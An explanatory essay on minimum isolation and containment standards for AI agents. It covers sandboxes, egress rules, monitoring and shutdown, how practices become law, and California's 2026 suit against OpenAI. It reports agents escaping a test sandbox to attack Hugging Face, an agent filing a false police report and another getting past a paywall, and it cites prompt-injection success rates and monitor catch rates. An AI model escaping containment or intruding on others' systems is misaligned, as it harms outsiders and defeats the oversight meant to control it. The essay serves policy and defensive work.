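# Minimum isolation and containment standards for AI agents in procurement and regulation

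## What isolation and containment mean, and how a practice becomes a requirement

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools that let it take actions such as running code or sending messages. Isolation is the technical separation of an agent from systems, data and networks it is not meant to reach. Containment combines isolation with monitoring, restricted permissions and the ability to stop the agent, to limit the harm when something goes wrong. Until recently, both were mostly matters for the engineers who built and ran agents. Buyers and governments are now asking whether some minimum should be compulsory, partly because of incidents such as the 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

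Suppose a city's permits office buys a coding agent to maintain the software behind its online forms. The agent can run programs, read the repository that stores the office's source code, and reach the internet to look up documentation and download software packages. It would be of little use without these abilities, but they also mean it could delete the code, send residents' data to a stranger or interfere with somebody else's computer. The cause might be a careless user, an outsider who plants instructions in something the agent reads, or a model that finds a route to its goal that nobody thought to forbid. *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering account published by the AI company Anthropic in May 2026, lists the same causes and argues for containment because a barrier around the agent holds whatever the cause.

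### The layers of containment

Written instructions from the office cannot force the agent to comply. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examines four widely used open-source agents and notes that the safety guidance in their configuration files acts only through the language model, so later text can override it. Training the model to resist planted instructions gives more protection. On a benchmark of such attacks, attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, and 5–6% of the time after 100 attempts that adapted to its defences. That is a good result, but the second figure matters more when an attacker can keep trying. The layers below are meant to keep working when an attack gets past the model.

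**Process and container separation.** The cheapest barrier comes with the operating system, which can limit a program to certain files and block its network access. This is the simplest kind of sandbox, a restricted environment in which an agent runs. Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code uses one on the programmer's own machine. The agent can read files but write only inside its project folder, and by default it has no network access. Previously, the tool asked permission for each risky step. Users approved roughly 93% of the requests and paid less attention as they saw more of them. The sandbox cut the number of requests by 84%. A container also gives the program its own view of the file system. But Docker, which makes container software, notes that containers on one machine share its kernel, the core of the operating system. A serious flaw in the kernel can therefore expose the whole machine.

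**Virtual machines.** A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and runs its own kernel, so an agent that took over that kernel would still have to get through the software underneath. Docker chose a light version, which starts in seconds, for its agent sandboxes. Anthropic put Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work, in a full virtual machine because its users cannot be expected to judge technical commands. The agent can still damage anything in the folder that the user shares with it. Anthropic first ran the whole agent in the virtual machine but found that any failure at start-up made the product unusable, so it moved the part that directs the agent outside and left only the code the agent executes inside. Anthropic judges the loss of security to be minimal, and that may well be right. But "runs in a virtual machine" could describe either design, so buyers should also ask which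 parts of the agent run inside.

**File and credential limits.** Least privilege means giving an agent only the permissions its task needs. The permits office might let the agent read its whole repository but write to only one part of it, and deny it any access to residents' records. Passwords and access keys need the most care. *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (Jaloza, 2026) describes a trade-off Microsoft faced with one of its own agents, where standing credentials let the agent work without waiting for a person but raised the risk. Cowork keeps the user's credentials outside the virtual machine and gives the agent a token for one session, which can be revoked separately. In all four agents that Pirch and colleagues tested, the control on file access ran at the same level of privilege as the part that processes incoming text, which makes the control much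 less effective. These limits also can't prevent an agent from misusing a permission its task needs, such as by making harmful changes to code it is allowed to edit.

An **egress rule** specifies which outside addresses an agent may send data to. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary advice from the US standards institute and two US security agencies, recommends a strict list of permitted addresses where possible, with any necessary traffic passing through a monitored gateway. Data can still leave through a permitted address, as once happened with Cowork. Anthropic concluded that a list of addresses is better understood as a grant of capabilities, because the agent gains every function available at each address. The permits office would therefore have to know what its approved sites can do.

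An **air gap** cuts every connection to outside networks, which removes that problem. But many commercial agents depend on a model that runs on the developer's servers, so they stop working when disconnected. An air gap is realistic for a laboratory, or for a buyer that runs a model on its own machines. Even then, people carry files in and out, and the agent can damage anything on its side of the gap.

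Monitoring, through logs and live alerts, limits how long a problem goes unnoticed. *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes many monitoring techniques as new and their efficacy and limits as poorly understood. Anthropic's automated check on Claude Code's actions catches about 83% of those that go beyond the agent's task. Monitoring can also conflict with isolation. Corporate security teams found that their own detection software could not monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine, because the isolation that contained the agent also blocked the software. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but concedes that this is not live monitoring.

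**Shutdown.** Someone must be able to stop the agent quickly. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, reported that an agent reached the internet from a training sandbox and ran for two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it. NIST, NSA and CISA advise organisations to build mechanisms that can rapidly block or terminate an agent's activity. Untested shutdown procedures may fail in an emergency, and the Australian Signals Directorate, in *Securing AI testing environments*, tells operators to test theirs. Stopping an agent does not recover data it has already sent.

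There is no agreed list of layers. The security engineer akingscote (2026) lists seven in *Sandboxing and AI*, including limits on computing resources, which matter to an office that pays by the hour. There is more agreement on using several layers at once. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommends overlapping them so that one catches what another misses. Anthropic found that the standard, widely used components in its products held, and the part that failed was a network filter it had written itself. It therefore makes sense for buyers to ask any seller which parts of the barrier it built itself.

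### Three settings

Advice on containment usually has one of three settings in mind, and it does not always carry over to the others.

The first is a laboratory, where a developer or an outside evaluator trains or tests a model. Testers may switch safeguards off on purpose to find the worst the model can do, and the people at risk are often outsiders who don't know a test is under way. AISI had an incident of this kind in its own cyber testing and paused its highest-risk evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes what changed before they resumed: tighter control of internet access, real-time monitoring and a review of how the institute designs its tests. The Australian guidance on testing environments also applies to laboratories and explicitly excludes agents in everyday operation. The American key practices are mainly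 for laboratories too, though they may also apply to deployers, the organisations that use agents in their own operations.

A provider that hosts agents runs them on its own servers for many customers, so it has to protect the servers from the agents and the customers from one another. In Anthropic's chat service, for example, Claude runs code in a container on Anthropic's servers, and the files last only for the session. Preparing that product was mostly conventional security work.

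In business use, as at the permits office, the agent has permission to act on real systems. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), written jointly with agencies from four other countries, says organisations should never give an agent broad or unrestricted access and should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A coding agent with write access to a public service may already go against that advice.

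A single purchase can fall into two settings. If the office buys a hosted agent, the provider must keep the office's data apart from other customers' data, and the office must decide what the agent may access. Proof that one has done its part doesn't show that the other has, and a cloud security certificate may cover only the provider's part. Developers are also deployers when their own staff use their agents, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats internal deployment as a separate stage between research and release to customers.

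Test results are also hard to transfer from one setting to another. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) proposes a weakest-link rule, under which a claim that a system is fit for deployment is only as strong as the weakest piece of evidence it needs. If an agent stayed inside a simulated network, that is evidence only about that network, with those permissions and that monitoring. If the office's network differs in a way that matters, somebody has to test the difference. The paper also distinguishes the technical sandbox from the *regulatory* sandbox, a legal arrangement in which an authority supervises a limited trial. A company can take part in a regulatory sandbox without isolating anything, so a seller who mentions "sandbox testing" should say which kind it was.

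### From good practice to requirement

Nothing so far is mandatory. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI says it hopes to help establish practices that could later inform formal standards, but is not seeking to mandate requirements. Practices usually start this way and then become requirements by several routes, which a single egress rule can illustrate.

As *guidance*, the rule is advice to restrict the agent's network access, strictly where possible. Although "where possible" is reasonable in advice, it doesn't work in an audit, because two assessors could reach opposite verdicts on the same system. A *standard* is an agreed technical document that states the rule precisely enough to check. For instance, it might require that the system refuse every outgoing connection except those on a written list, and that a named person approve each change. Standards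 bodies publish these documents, and most are voluntary when first published.

*Conformity assessment* is any procedure for showing that a product or organisation meets a standard. It runs from the seller's own declaration to an outside audit, and the distance between those two is large. *Certification* is a written statement by an independent body that a product or organisation meets the standard. *Accreditation* sits one level up: a recognised authority confirms that the certifier, or the testing laboratory, is competent to do this work. The city office might see a certificate; it would rarely see the accreditation behind it, and a certificate from a body that nobody has accredited may be worth little. (US federal agencies formerly also used "accreditation" for a decision to let a computer system operate. They now call that authorization.)

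The remaining forms make the rule binding. A *contract clause* makes it a promise to one buyer. An *insurance condition* makes it a term of cover. A *statute* makes it law for everyone within its scope, whether or not they have agreed to it.

| Form | Who writes it | Who checks it | What follows from a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | A public agency, institute or industry group | Usually nobody | Nothing directly, though a court may consult it on what reasonable care required |
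| Standard | A standards body, through expert committees | Nobody, until someone asks for an assessment | The organisation can no longer truthfully claim to meet it |
| Conformity assessment | The standards body, regulator or scheme owner sets the procedure | The seller, the buyer or an outside assessor | Corrections, a failed assessment, or liability for a false declaration |
| Certification | The scheme owner sets the rules and the certifier issues the certificate | The certifier, often with repeat audits | Suspension or loss of the certificate |
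| Accreditation | The accreditation body, usually applying international standards for certifiers and laboratories | The accreditation body | The certifier loses its recognition, and its certificates lose value |
| Contract clause | Buyer and seller | The buyer, or an auditor the contract names | Damages, withheld payment or termination, as the contract and general law provide |
| Insurance condition | The insurer, sometimes after negotiation | The insurer, before cover begins or after a claim | Reduced or refused payment, or loss of cover, within the limits of insurance law |
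| Statute | A legislature, often leaving detail to a regulator | A regulator and the courts | Fines or orders, and in some cases lawsuits by those harmed |

These forms are mostly used together. A contract can require a certificate, the certificate refers to a standard, and the standard may have begun as a paragraph of guidance. A statute can also refer to a standard, so the legislature doesn't have to write technical rules. A contract is by far the quickest of the binding routes, since the permits office could write an egress rule into its next purchase, but it binds only the seller who signs, and a seller may not negotiate with a small office.

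All of this depends on someone being able to inspect the safeguards. The programmer Willison (2026) complains that makers of sandboxing products rarely document them thoroughly, which makes it hard to know how far to trust them; he praised Anthropic's account as an exception. Anthropic also published the code of Claude Code's sandbox, so outsiders can inspect it. If a seller offers neither documentation nor code, a buyer whose contract demands "appropriate isolation" can dispute compliance afterwards but can check little beforehand. Whether a rule should name the safeguard or only the result it must achieve is a separate and difficult choice.

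Any proposed requirement, in a tender or in a bill, can be examined by asking what must be isolated from what, who verifies it, and what happens when it fails. For the permits office, the agent must be isolated from residents' records, from standing credentials and from every outside address not on a short list. At present, the office's own technical staff would probably verify this, working from whatever the seller has published. What happens after a failure depends on the contract, and if the contract doesn't cover it, the office must rely on general law to settle who pays.

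## The 2026 Hugging Face break-in and California's lawsuit against OpenAI

The permits office has a contract with its seller, but outsiders usually have none with the company whose agent attacks them. Where no minimum standard is binding, only general law protects them. A lawsuit California filed in November 2026 tests how much protection that law gives.

### The break-in and what followed

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. California says about 700 agents were involved and the attack lasted roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face reported that the agents had accessed five customer datasets and that nothing else its customers use was affected. In a report of 26 August, OpenAI acknowledged that the agents had also compromised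 parts of its own research infrastructure, but said the incident had not affected its customers' data or interrupted its services. The loss of five datasets is modest compared with large data breaches, and much of the dispute since then has concerned what such agents might do in future incidents.

Other laboratories then disclosed incidents. Four nonprofit groups list several in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a suit of 12 November against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Relying on press reports, they say that an Anthropic model gave the Philadelphia police a false report and that Anthropic's Claude got behind a paywall to reach the State of Georgia's vote counts. The groups allege that the companies were soon investigating dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of such events. Those numbers are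 hard to interpret because there is no agreed definition of losing control of an agent. One total can include both an intrusion into a government health database and an agent that opened a page it shouldn't have. Laboratories that search their records more thoroughly will also report more incidents.

Fifteen state governments quickly joined in demanding an explanation from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena, a binding demand for information, at the end of the month. His office said in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) that it was also monitoring the rest of the industry's compliance with state law, but so far it has sued only OpenAI.

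### What California alleges

Bonta filed the case on 16 November in San Francisco Superior Court, on behalf of the people of California. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, and OpenAI Group PBC, the company it controls. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two statutes. Section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code, part of the state's Unfair Competition Law, covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Section 3494 of the Civil Code lets public authorities abate, or end, a public nuisance, which is an interference with rights shared by a community or a large number of people. The Florida Attorney General had already combined similar claims against OpenAI in June, but over harm to ChatGPT users, whereas Hugging Face was harmed by a test of models that OpenAI had not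 released.

California wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and abate the nuisance. It also seeks restitution of money or property that OpenAI improperly obtained, the surrender of any profits from the practices, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The total penalty depends heavily on what the court counts as one violation. If it counted 80 containment failures, each defendant would owe $200,000, a small sum for OpenAI. Counting each time a misleading statement reached a Californian could produce a far larger total. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson, calculated by counting individual marketing communications. The state therefore has a financial reason to focus on OpenAI's statements as well as its agents' actions. Hugging Face would probably receive little, because the Unfair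 Competition Law doesn't provide for damages.

California pleads its facts "on information and belief", a standard phrase for claims a plaintiff believes but has not yet proved. Its central allegation is that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". It argues that OpenAI knew its models could carry out cyberattacks on their own and behaved unpredictably, yet tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out or removed safeguards that it builds into its public models. That last point is weaker than it sounds, because such tests often call for removing safeguards. The better argument is that a laboratory that does so needs a stronger barrier around the model.

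California further alleges that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that agents had already left the test environment. OpenAI would look more culpable if it saw the signs and ignored them than if it missed them through poor monitoring, but the state doesn't have to choose between the two yet. LASST, a legal nonprofit that sued OpenAI in September, makes the more serious claim that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*.

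The state also alleges that OpenAI misled its customers and the public by assuring them that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in sandboxes strong enough to contain them. It further alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later, so it will find it hard to maintain that it was monitoring its agents constantly.

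California also says that OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents, according to Xinhua's report on the complaint. It might have hidden serious cases, or it might have used a lower threshold when answering the state than when informing the public. Bonta's office says it cannot tell, because OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public material, blog posts and redacted messages. Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, lists some of the other organisations the state names, including the Wikimedia Foundation, and notes that OpenAI has warned dozens more that its agents entered their systems.

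### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI has so far responded with a statement to the press, which Smalley (2026) quotes at length in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*. The company says it published a technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, notified the organisations affected, strengthened its safeguards and set up a framework for disclosing further incidents. It promises to keep working with Bonta's office on industry-wide safety standards. Its main complaint is that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that, it says, every major laboratory has identified.

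That complaint is a weak legal defence. A state may sue one company without suing its competitors, and a common practice can still be careless. In 1932, a US appeals court held tugboat owners liable for failing to carry radios that could have warned them of a storm, although few tugs carried them at the time. The argument may even help California, because if every major laboratory has identified the problem, OpenAI can hardly claim that it was unforeseeable. The argument does raise a fair question about the remedy, since an order against OpenAI would leave the other laboratories free to run similar tests behind similar barriers, and the public would be only a little safer.

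In August, OpenAI also promised more isolated sandboxes, restricted internet access and more monitoring, according to *'Autonomous' Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (Lecher, 2026). In the same statement, the company warned that without sufficient safeguards its models "can find and exploit security weaknesses across multiple computer systems". This warning would make it difficult for OpenAI to call a later escape unforeseeable, though it cannot prove what the company knew before July.

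No answer, motion or ruling in the case had been reported by early December. That is unsurprising this early, since a defendant in California normally has 30 days to respond after being served. In a newsletter on 22 November, Bonta repeated that OpenAI had disregarded red flags, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI called LASST's earlier suit "completely without merit", so it will probably contest this one too.

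### Proving the case without a written standard

Neither of the two statutes mentions AI, sandboxes or isolation. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan argues that the general law of civil wrongs will largely govern frontier AI development while there is so little regulation in advance. Bonta's case also draws on general law, and he describes the duty as "Don't do things that can hurt people without proper safeguards in place" (quoted by Wells (2026) in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*). A court has to decide which safeguards were "proper" for a cybersecurity test in July 2026, and no statute or binding standard defines them.

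Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state can win by showing that a practice was fraudulent, unfair or unlawful. Each ground has a different test, and "fraudulent" is the easiest to use here. California must show that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive ordinary members of the public, but it doesn't have to prove that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone or that anyone relied on the statements. The court then judges OpenAI against what it said. For example, if a company says that its test network has no route to the internet, a court can find out whether that was true.

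OpenAI has several possible defenses against the deception claim. Courts tend to treat a company's vague praise of its own product as opinion, and "robust monitoring" is vaguer than a claim about internet access. The sandbox may also have been sound when OpenAI described it, even though it later failed, so the state needs evidence about its condition at that time. OpenAI can also question whether the statements misled anyone about something that mattered to them. Few people choose a chatbot based on how its maker tests unreleased models, and the attack's victims were not harmed as customers. This mismatch between the audience for the statements and the victims of the test is probably the claim's biggest weakness.

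"Unfair" applies more directly to the containment itself, but its meaning is less settled. Some California courts weigh a practice's harm against its usefulness, while others require a link to a policy the legislature has already declared. If the court weighs harm against usefulness, OpenAI can argue that dangerous tests protect the public by finding problems before release. The state can accept that and still ask whether the same test would have been just as useful on a better-isolated network. OpenAI has since promised such isolation, which suggests it was possible earlier, but California's evidence code generally bars a plaintiff from using later repairs to prove earlier fault.

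To show that a practice was "unlawful", the state must show that it violated another law, and no California statute sets a minimum for containing agents. SB 53, the state's law on frontier developers, mainly requires them to publish and follow their own safety frameworks. The state could also rely on the computer crime law that LASST invokes. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) quotes LASST's argument that OpenAI "is responsible for the conduct of its agents". *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) explains that LASST also cites section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, in force since January 2026, which stops a defendant from arguing that its AI caused the harm autonomously. But that section doesn't establish that OpenAI accessed Hugging Face's systems "knowingly", as the computer crime law requires, so what the company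 knew remains in dispute.

The nuisance claim is difficult for a different reason. A public nuisance must be a substantial and unreasonable interference with rights that many people share, and an intrusion into five datasets at one company does not obviously qualify. California therefore stresses the other incidents and the continuing threat to any computer connected to the internet. Attorney General Bonta adds in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. The closest helpful precedent may be a 2017 case in which a California appeals court held former paint makers liable for a public nuisance because they had promoted lead paint for use in homes despite knowing the danger. But the lead was still on the walls when that case came to trial. OpenAI will say that it has already fixed its test environments,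 and if the court agrees, there may be little left to abate, though penalties for past deception would still be possible.

Two federal data security cases, neither binding on a California court, suggest how a court might deal with the missing standard. When the US Federal Trade Commission sued the hotel company Wyndham after a series of hacks, Wyndham argued that nobody had told it what security the law required. A federal appeals court rejected that argument in 2015, holding that the company had fair notice that a court could find its practices unfair. In 2018 another appeals court threw out the commission's order against LabMD, a medical laboratory, because the order required a reasonable security programme without saying what that involved. California may be able to establish liability without a written standard, but it will probably need something close to one when it asks for an order.

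Until then, OpenAI's internal policies are the nearest substitute. Breaking an internal policy is not in itself illegal, but it suggests that the company recognised a risk and thought a precaution was feasible. If the company told the public that it followed the policy, the breach also makes that statement false. OpenAI's commitments to the state may carry more weight. According to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a summary of a Politico report, Bonta's 2025 agreement to OpenAI's restructuring required an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. Depending on the wording, that duty may not extend to the network on which staff test the models.

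Internal documents could matter more than anything OpenAI has published. Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence* describes how juries in New Mexico and California saw evidence of what the social media company Meta knew about harm to young users, including employee warnings it had disregarded. Meta lost both cases. Bonta's office does not yet have comparable material from OpenAI but can demand it if the case goes ahead. But a judge would probably decide this case without a jury, because California's Supreme Court held in 2020 that there is no right to one in penalty cases under the Unfair Competition Law. A judge may be less swayed by embarrassing internal emails than a jury would be.

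### What a recognised minimum would change

The trial would be much simpler if, in July 2026, California law had required three things of any laboratory that tested a model's hacking ability: a written list of permitted outside connections, live monitoring, and a shutdown procedure that staff had rehearsed. The state would ask whether the list existed and the network enforced it, whether anyone was watching on the days in question, and when staff had last practised a shutdown. Failing any requirement would make the practice unlawful, without an argument about what the public understood by "secure". If the law had also required proper records, Bonta's office would depend less on what OpenAI chose to hand over.

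But a minimum would also restrict the state. If OpenAI had met all three requirements and its agents had escaped anyway, California would find it harder to argue that the test was careless. How much harder would depend on the minimum's legal form. Following a voluntary standard is evidence of reasonable care, but a court can still decide that it wasn't enough. A company is much safer if a statute expressly permits its conduct, because California courts will not then condemn it as unfair competition. A weak statute could therefore protect a company whose test was dangerous. This risk is serious for laboratory testing, because a minimum written for ordinary office agents would probably be far too lenient for hundreds of agents that a company is testing for their ability to attack computers.

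A common minimum standard would give OpenAI some certainty about what the law required before it ran a test. OpenAI could also answer a charge of misleading the public with an assessor's report instead of its own assurances. The standard would address its objection to being singled out, because the same requirements would apply to Anthropic, Google and the rest. But OpenAI would lose much of its room to argue about what was reasonable, since it would have little defense if it missed a clear requirement.

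A minimum standard written now can't settle this case, and a court should be wary of judging a test in July by advice that appeared later. Outsiders like Hugging Face have the most to gain from a future standard, because an assessor could check a laboratory's monitoring before a test begins, whereas a lawsuit comes after the damage. Even in a fairly basic check, the assessor might ask how the company would find out if an agent escaped, and relying on someone else to report it would be a poor answer.

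The case itself might also produce a standard. If California wins, the court will have to tell OpenAI what to do in terms clear enough to enforce. If the parties settle, they will probably write those terms themselves. Either document would bind only OpenAI, though lawyers at other laboratories would read it closely. That would be better than no standard, but a judge and two opposing legal teams, working from one company's failures, are not the obvious people to write technical rules for an industry. Michelle Lopes Maldonado of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank with AI developers among its funders, sees this kind of litigation as reflecting frustration at the lack of a uniform federal standard. *The lawsuits that could give AI its 'Big Tobacco' moment* quotes her on Florida's suit, but her point applies equally to California's. Scientists who signed an open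 letter in October 2026 want a dedicated standards body to write the technical rules instead.

### Do such lawsuits discourage promises?

If OpenAI loses because it called its test environments secure, other companies' lawyers may well delete the word, since a company that says nothing about its sandboxes can't mislead anyone about them. Companies might also replace strict internal policies with ones too loose to break. In its next tender, the permits office would then receive only a commitment to "industry-leading safety" from a seller that used to describe its isolation in detail.

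The lawsuits could also discourage companies from disclosing incidents and risks. California uses OpenAI's admission of more than 80 incidents as evidence that the company's tests remain dangerous. The nonprofits' suit against five companies quotes the companies' frank warnings about catastrophic risk, including one in Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public. A laboratory that searched thoroughly for its own failures and published them could be in a worse legal position than a rival that did not search for them.

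This is a real drawback, but it doesn't justify excusing false statements. A buyer can't rely on a promise that the seller is free to break, and a vague promise is little better than a false one. Silence is risky too, since California also complains that OpenAI disclosed too little, and a seller that won't describe its safeguards may lose customers who need to know about them. In any case, securities law requires companies that sell shares to the public to disclose their main risks, and SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks.

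Regulators have been suing companies for breaking their privacy policies since around 2000, and companies have kept publishing them, partly because California began requiring commercial websites to post one in 2004. But many policies became long and vague, and they tell readers little about what the company does with personal data. Containment statements could easily become just as uninformative if the law requires a document but leaves its contents to the company.

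California's suit can punish a misleading promise, but it can't make other companies promise anything specific. A better rule would specify what companies must disclose. It could require a laboratory to state whether its test network has any outside connection, who monitors it and at what hours, and how many incidents of a defined kind occurred in the past year. A company could not avoid those questions by writing less. It would also help to treat promptly corrected mistakes more leniently than concealed ones, since otherwise a company's safest course after an escape is to investigate as little as possible.

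## Government guidance and the scientists' call for a standards body

A judge deciding what counts as "proper safeguards" will probably look at official advice, and so will the permits office when it drafts its next tender. By the end of November 2026, governments had published three texts that deal directly with containing agents. All three are voluntary, and they address different readers. Only some of their recommendations are precise enough for an auditor to check.

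### Three texts

The broadest guidance is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), whose Canadian edition is the source of the earlier advice to keep agents to low-risk tasks. Six cyber agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States wrote it, and CISA (2026), one of the two American agencies, announced it on 1 May. It covers agents from design to daily operation and makes more than 100 recommendations, grouped by whether they mainly concern developers, vendors or operators. The agencies give buyers less attention, but they suggest that operators consult the design advice when choosing an agent, and they point buyers to CISA's advice on software bills of materials, which list the components inside a product.

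The Australian Signals Directorate published the second text, on testing environments, on 12 November. It covers tests of what a model can do in a cyberattack, and tests of agents that an organisation wants to add to its cyber defences. It concentrates on the riskier cases, where the agent can run code or use credentials, or where testers have weakened the model's own safeguards. It is written mainly for the senior leaders who authorise such tests, such as heads of information security. This is sensible, because even when engineers have built a good barrier, someone senior has to decide whether a test is worth its risk. The text refers readers to the May guidance for agents in everyday use.

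Researchers from the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research centre, developed the third text, which the Canadian AI Safety Institute published in November. The University of Toronto's *U of T and Vector researchers develop guidance on AI agent containment* describes it as a playbook for keeping agents from causing harm beyond their intended tasks, which organisations can adapt to their own level of risk. It covers how to restrict an agent's access and limit the damage if something goes wrong, according to Kervin's (2026) *U of T and Vector researchers create AI agent containment guidelines*. The Government of Canada's *Question Period Note* describes the Safety Institute as a research body inside Canada's ministry for innovation and economic development. By contrast, cyber agencies wrote the other two texts.

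| Text | Scope | Main readers | An auditor could check as written | Depends on judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-country guidance (May) | Agents from design to everyday use | Developers, vendors and operators in government, critical infrastructure and industry | Agents cannot write to logs or change their own privileges; systems refuse any agent missing from a registry; a person reviews requests to delete logs | Isolating agents "where possible"; keeping them to low-risk tasks; "robust" checks on inputs; when to allow more autonomy |
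| Australian guidance on testing (November) | Tests of cyber capability and of agents for cyber defence; not agents in everyday use | Senior leaders who authorise tests | Operators have tested the emergency shutdown; they can revoke the agent's credentials | Whether the threat modelling is good enough; how far to limit permissions; how short a "short-lived" credential should be |
| Canadian guidance on containment (November) | Keeping agents from causing harm beyond their intended tasks | Organisations that use agents | The safeguards an organisation has adopted, once it has written them down | The organisation's level of risk, and how far to adapt the playbook to it |

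### What an auditor could check

Only three of the 100-odd recommendations in the May guidance appear under the heading of isolation. The first is to keep agents in enclaves from which they cannot write to logs, which an auditor can test by trying to change a log from the agent's account. The second is to separate high-risk agents into distinct domains, which an auditor could check if "high-risk" were defined. The third is to use isolation and segmentation to limit the "blast radius" of a failure, which almost any barrier would seem to do to some degree. The vagueness is understandable in advice meant for both power companies and software firms, but a buyer who copies these recommendations into a contract gets only one clearly testable requirement.

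The advice on identity is much more precise. The agencies want each agent to have its own cryptographic keys, and systems to deny access to any key that is not in a trusted registry. An auditor can test this by presenting an unregistered key and checking whether access is denied. In August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) turned similar ideas into numbered security controls. ISM-2133 gives every agent a unique identity, distinct from staff accounts and other agents. ISM-2134 calls for a register of agents, and the agency says each entry must include the agent's owner, its business purpose and the credentials it uses. An assessor could compare the register with the agents actually running in a day or two.

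A register of AI agents doesn't restrict what they can access. A permits office could list its coding agent correctly and still give it access to every resident's record. The register would help after a failure, when staff need to know whose agent it is and which credentials to revoke. If governments base requirements on what is easiest to check, they may end up with agents that are well documented but have far too much access.

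A precise rule can also be a bad one. The May guidance lists network egress among the actions that a person should review or approve. Compliance would be simple to check, but the permits office's agent might fetch software packages dozens of times a day, and people who face that many requests pay less attention to each one, as Anthropic found with Claude Code. It would be better to have a person approve the list of addresses the agent may contact and let the system enforce it.

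Recommendations that depend on judgement can still be useful in an audit if the organisation writes its judgement down first. The agencies recommend classifying an agent's actions by their likely impact and how easily someone could reverse them. An auditor could check whether the reasons for the classification make sense and whether the settings match it. The same method seems to suit the Canadian playbook, which has an adjustable level of risk. But an organisation looking for an easy audit can rate its own risk as low, so the buyer or the regulator should set minimum risk ratings. For example, a tender could state that write access to a public service is never low-risk.

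The shutdown test is the easiest item in the Australian testing guidance to audit. The auditor asks for the date and result of the last test, then watches another. Threat modelling is much harder to audit, because an auditor can confirm that a threat model exists but not that it covers what the agent will actually try. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners admit in the May guidance that gaps in current evaluation methods make it "nearly impossible" to validate agents' security reliably. If they are right, an audit today can usefully establish that certain safeguards are in place and working, but not that the agent is secure.

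### What the scientists want

*An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (October 2026) goes further than any of these texts. Its 420 signatories include the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton (Kervin, *Scientists want tighter controls after AI containment failures*, 2026) and dozens of Canadian academics (The Canadian Press, *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless changes are made*, 2026). Many of the others are security researchers, among them the Stanford cryptographer Dan Boneh. AI alignment researchers, who try to make models behave as intended, tend to attribute the year's incidents to models acting unpredictably, while security engineers tend to attribute them to careless sandboxing. The signatories think both explanations are right and want more work on both problems.

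The scientists make three recommendations. First, organisations that develop, deploy or test "cyber-capable" models should immediately adopt "high-assurance" containment and initially disconnect those models from the internet by default. Second, an international body, set up in consultation with governments and with experts from both fields, should standardise best practice for alignment and for containment that permits more outside access than an air gap. Third, organisations should have to report containment failures to this body, which would keep a record of them that eventually becomes public.

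The signatories call for an air gap only "initially", as a stopgap while nobody can predict well what a model will do. They argue that the range of actions a containment system permits should depend on how confident people are that the model won't cause a security failure. That confidence is low at present, so the range should be narrow. It can widen as alignment research makes models more predictable and engineers build stronger sandboxes. The new body would write the rules for containment after the air gap.

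The air gap is also the one recommendation in the letter that an auditor could check more or less as written, since the auditor only has to establish whether the network has an outside connection. The body would replace it with a standard for connected agents, which would be much harder to check. That standard would have to specify which connections are acceptable for which models, based partly on evidence about a model's behaviour, and the cyber agencies say that kind of evidence is immature.

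### Can a disconnected agent earn its keep?

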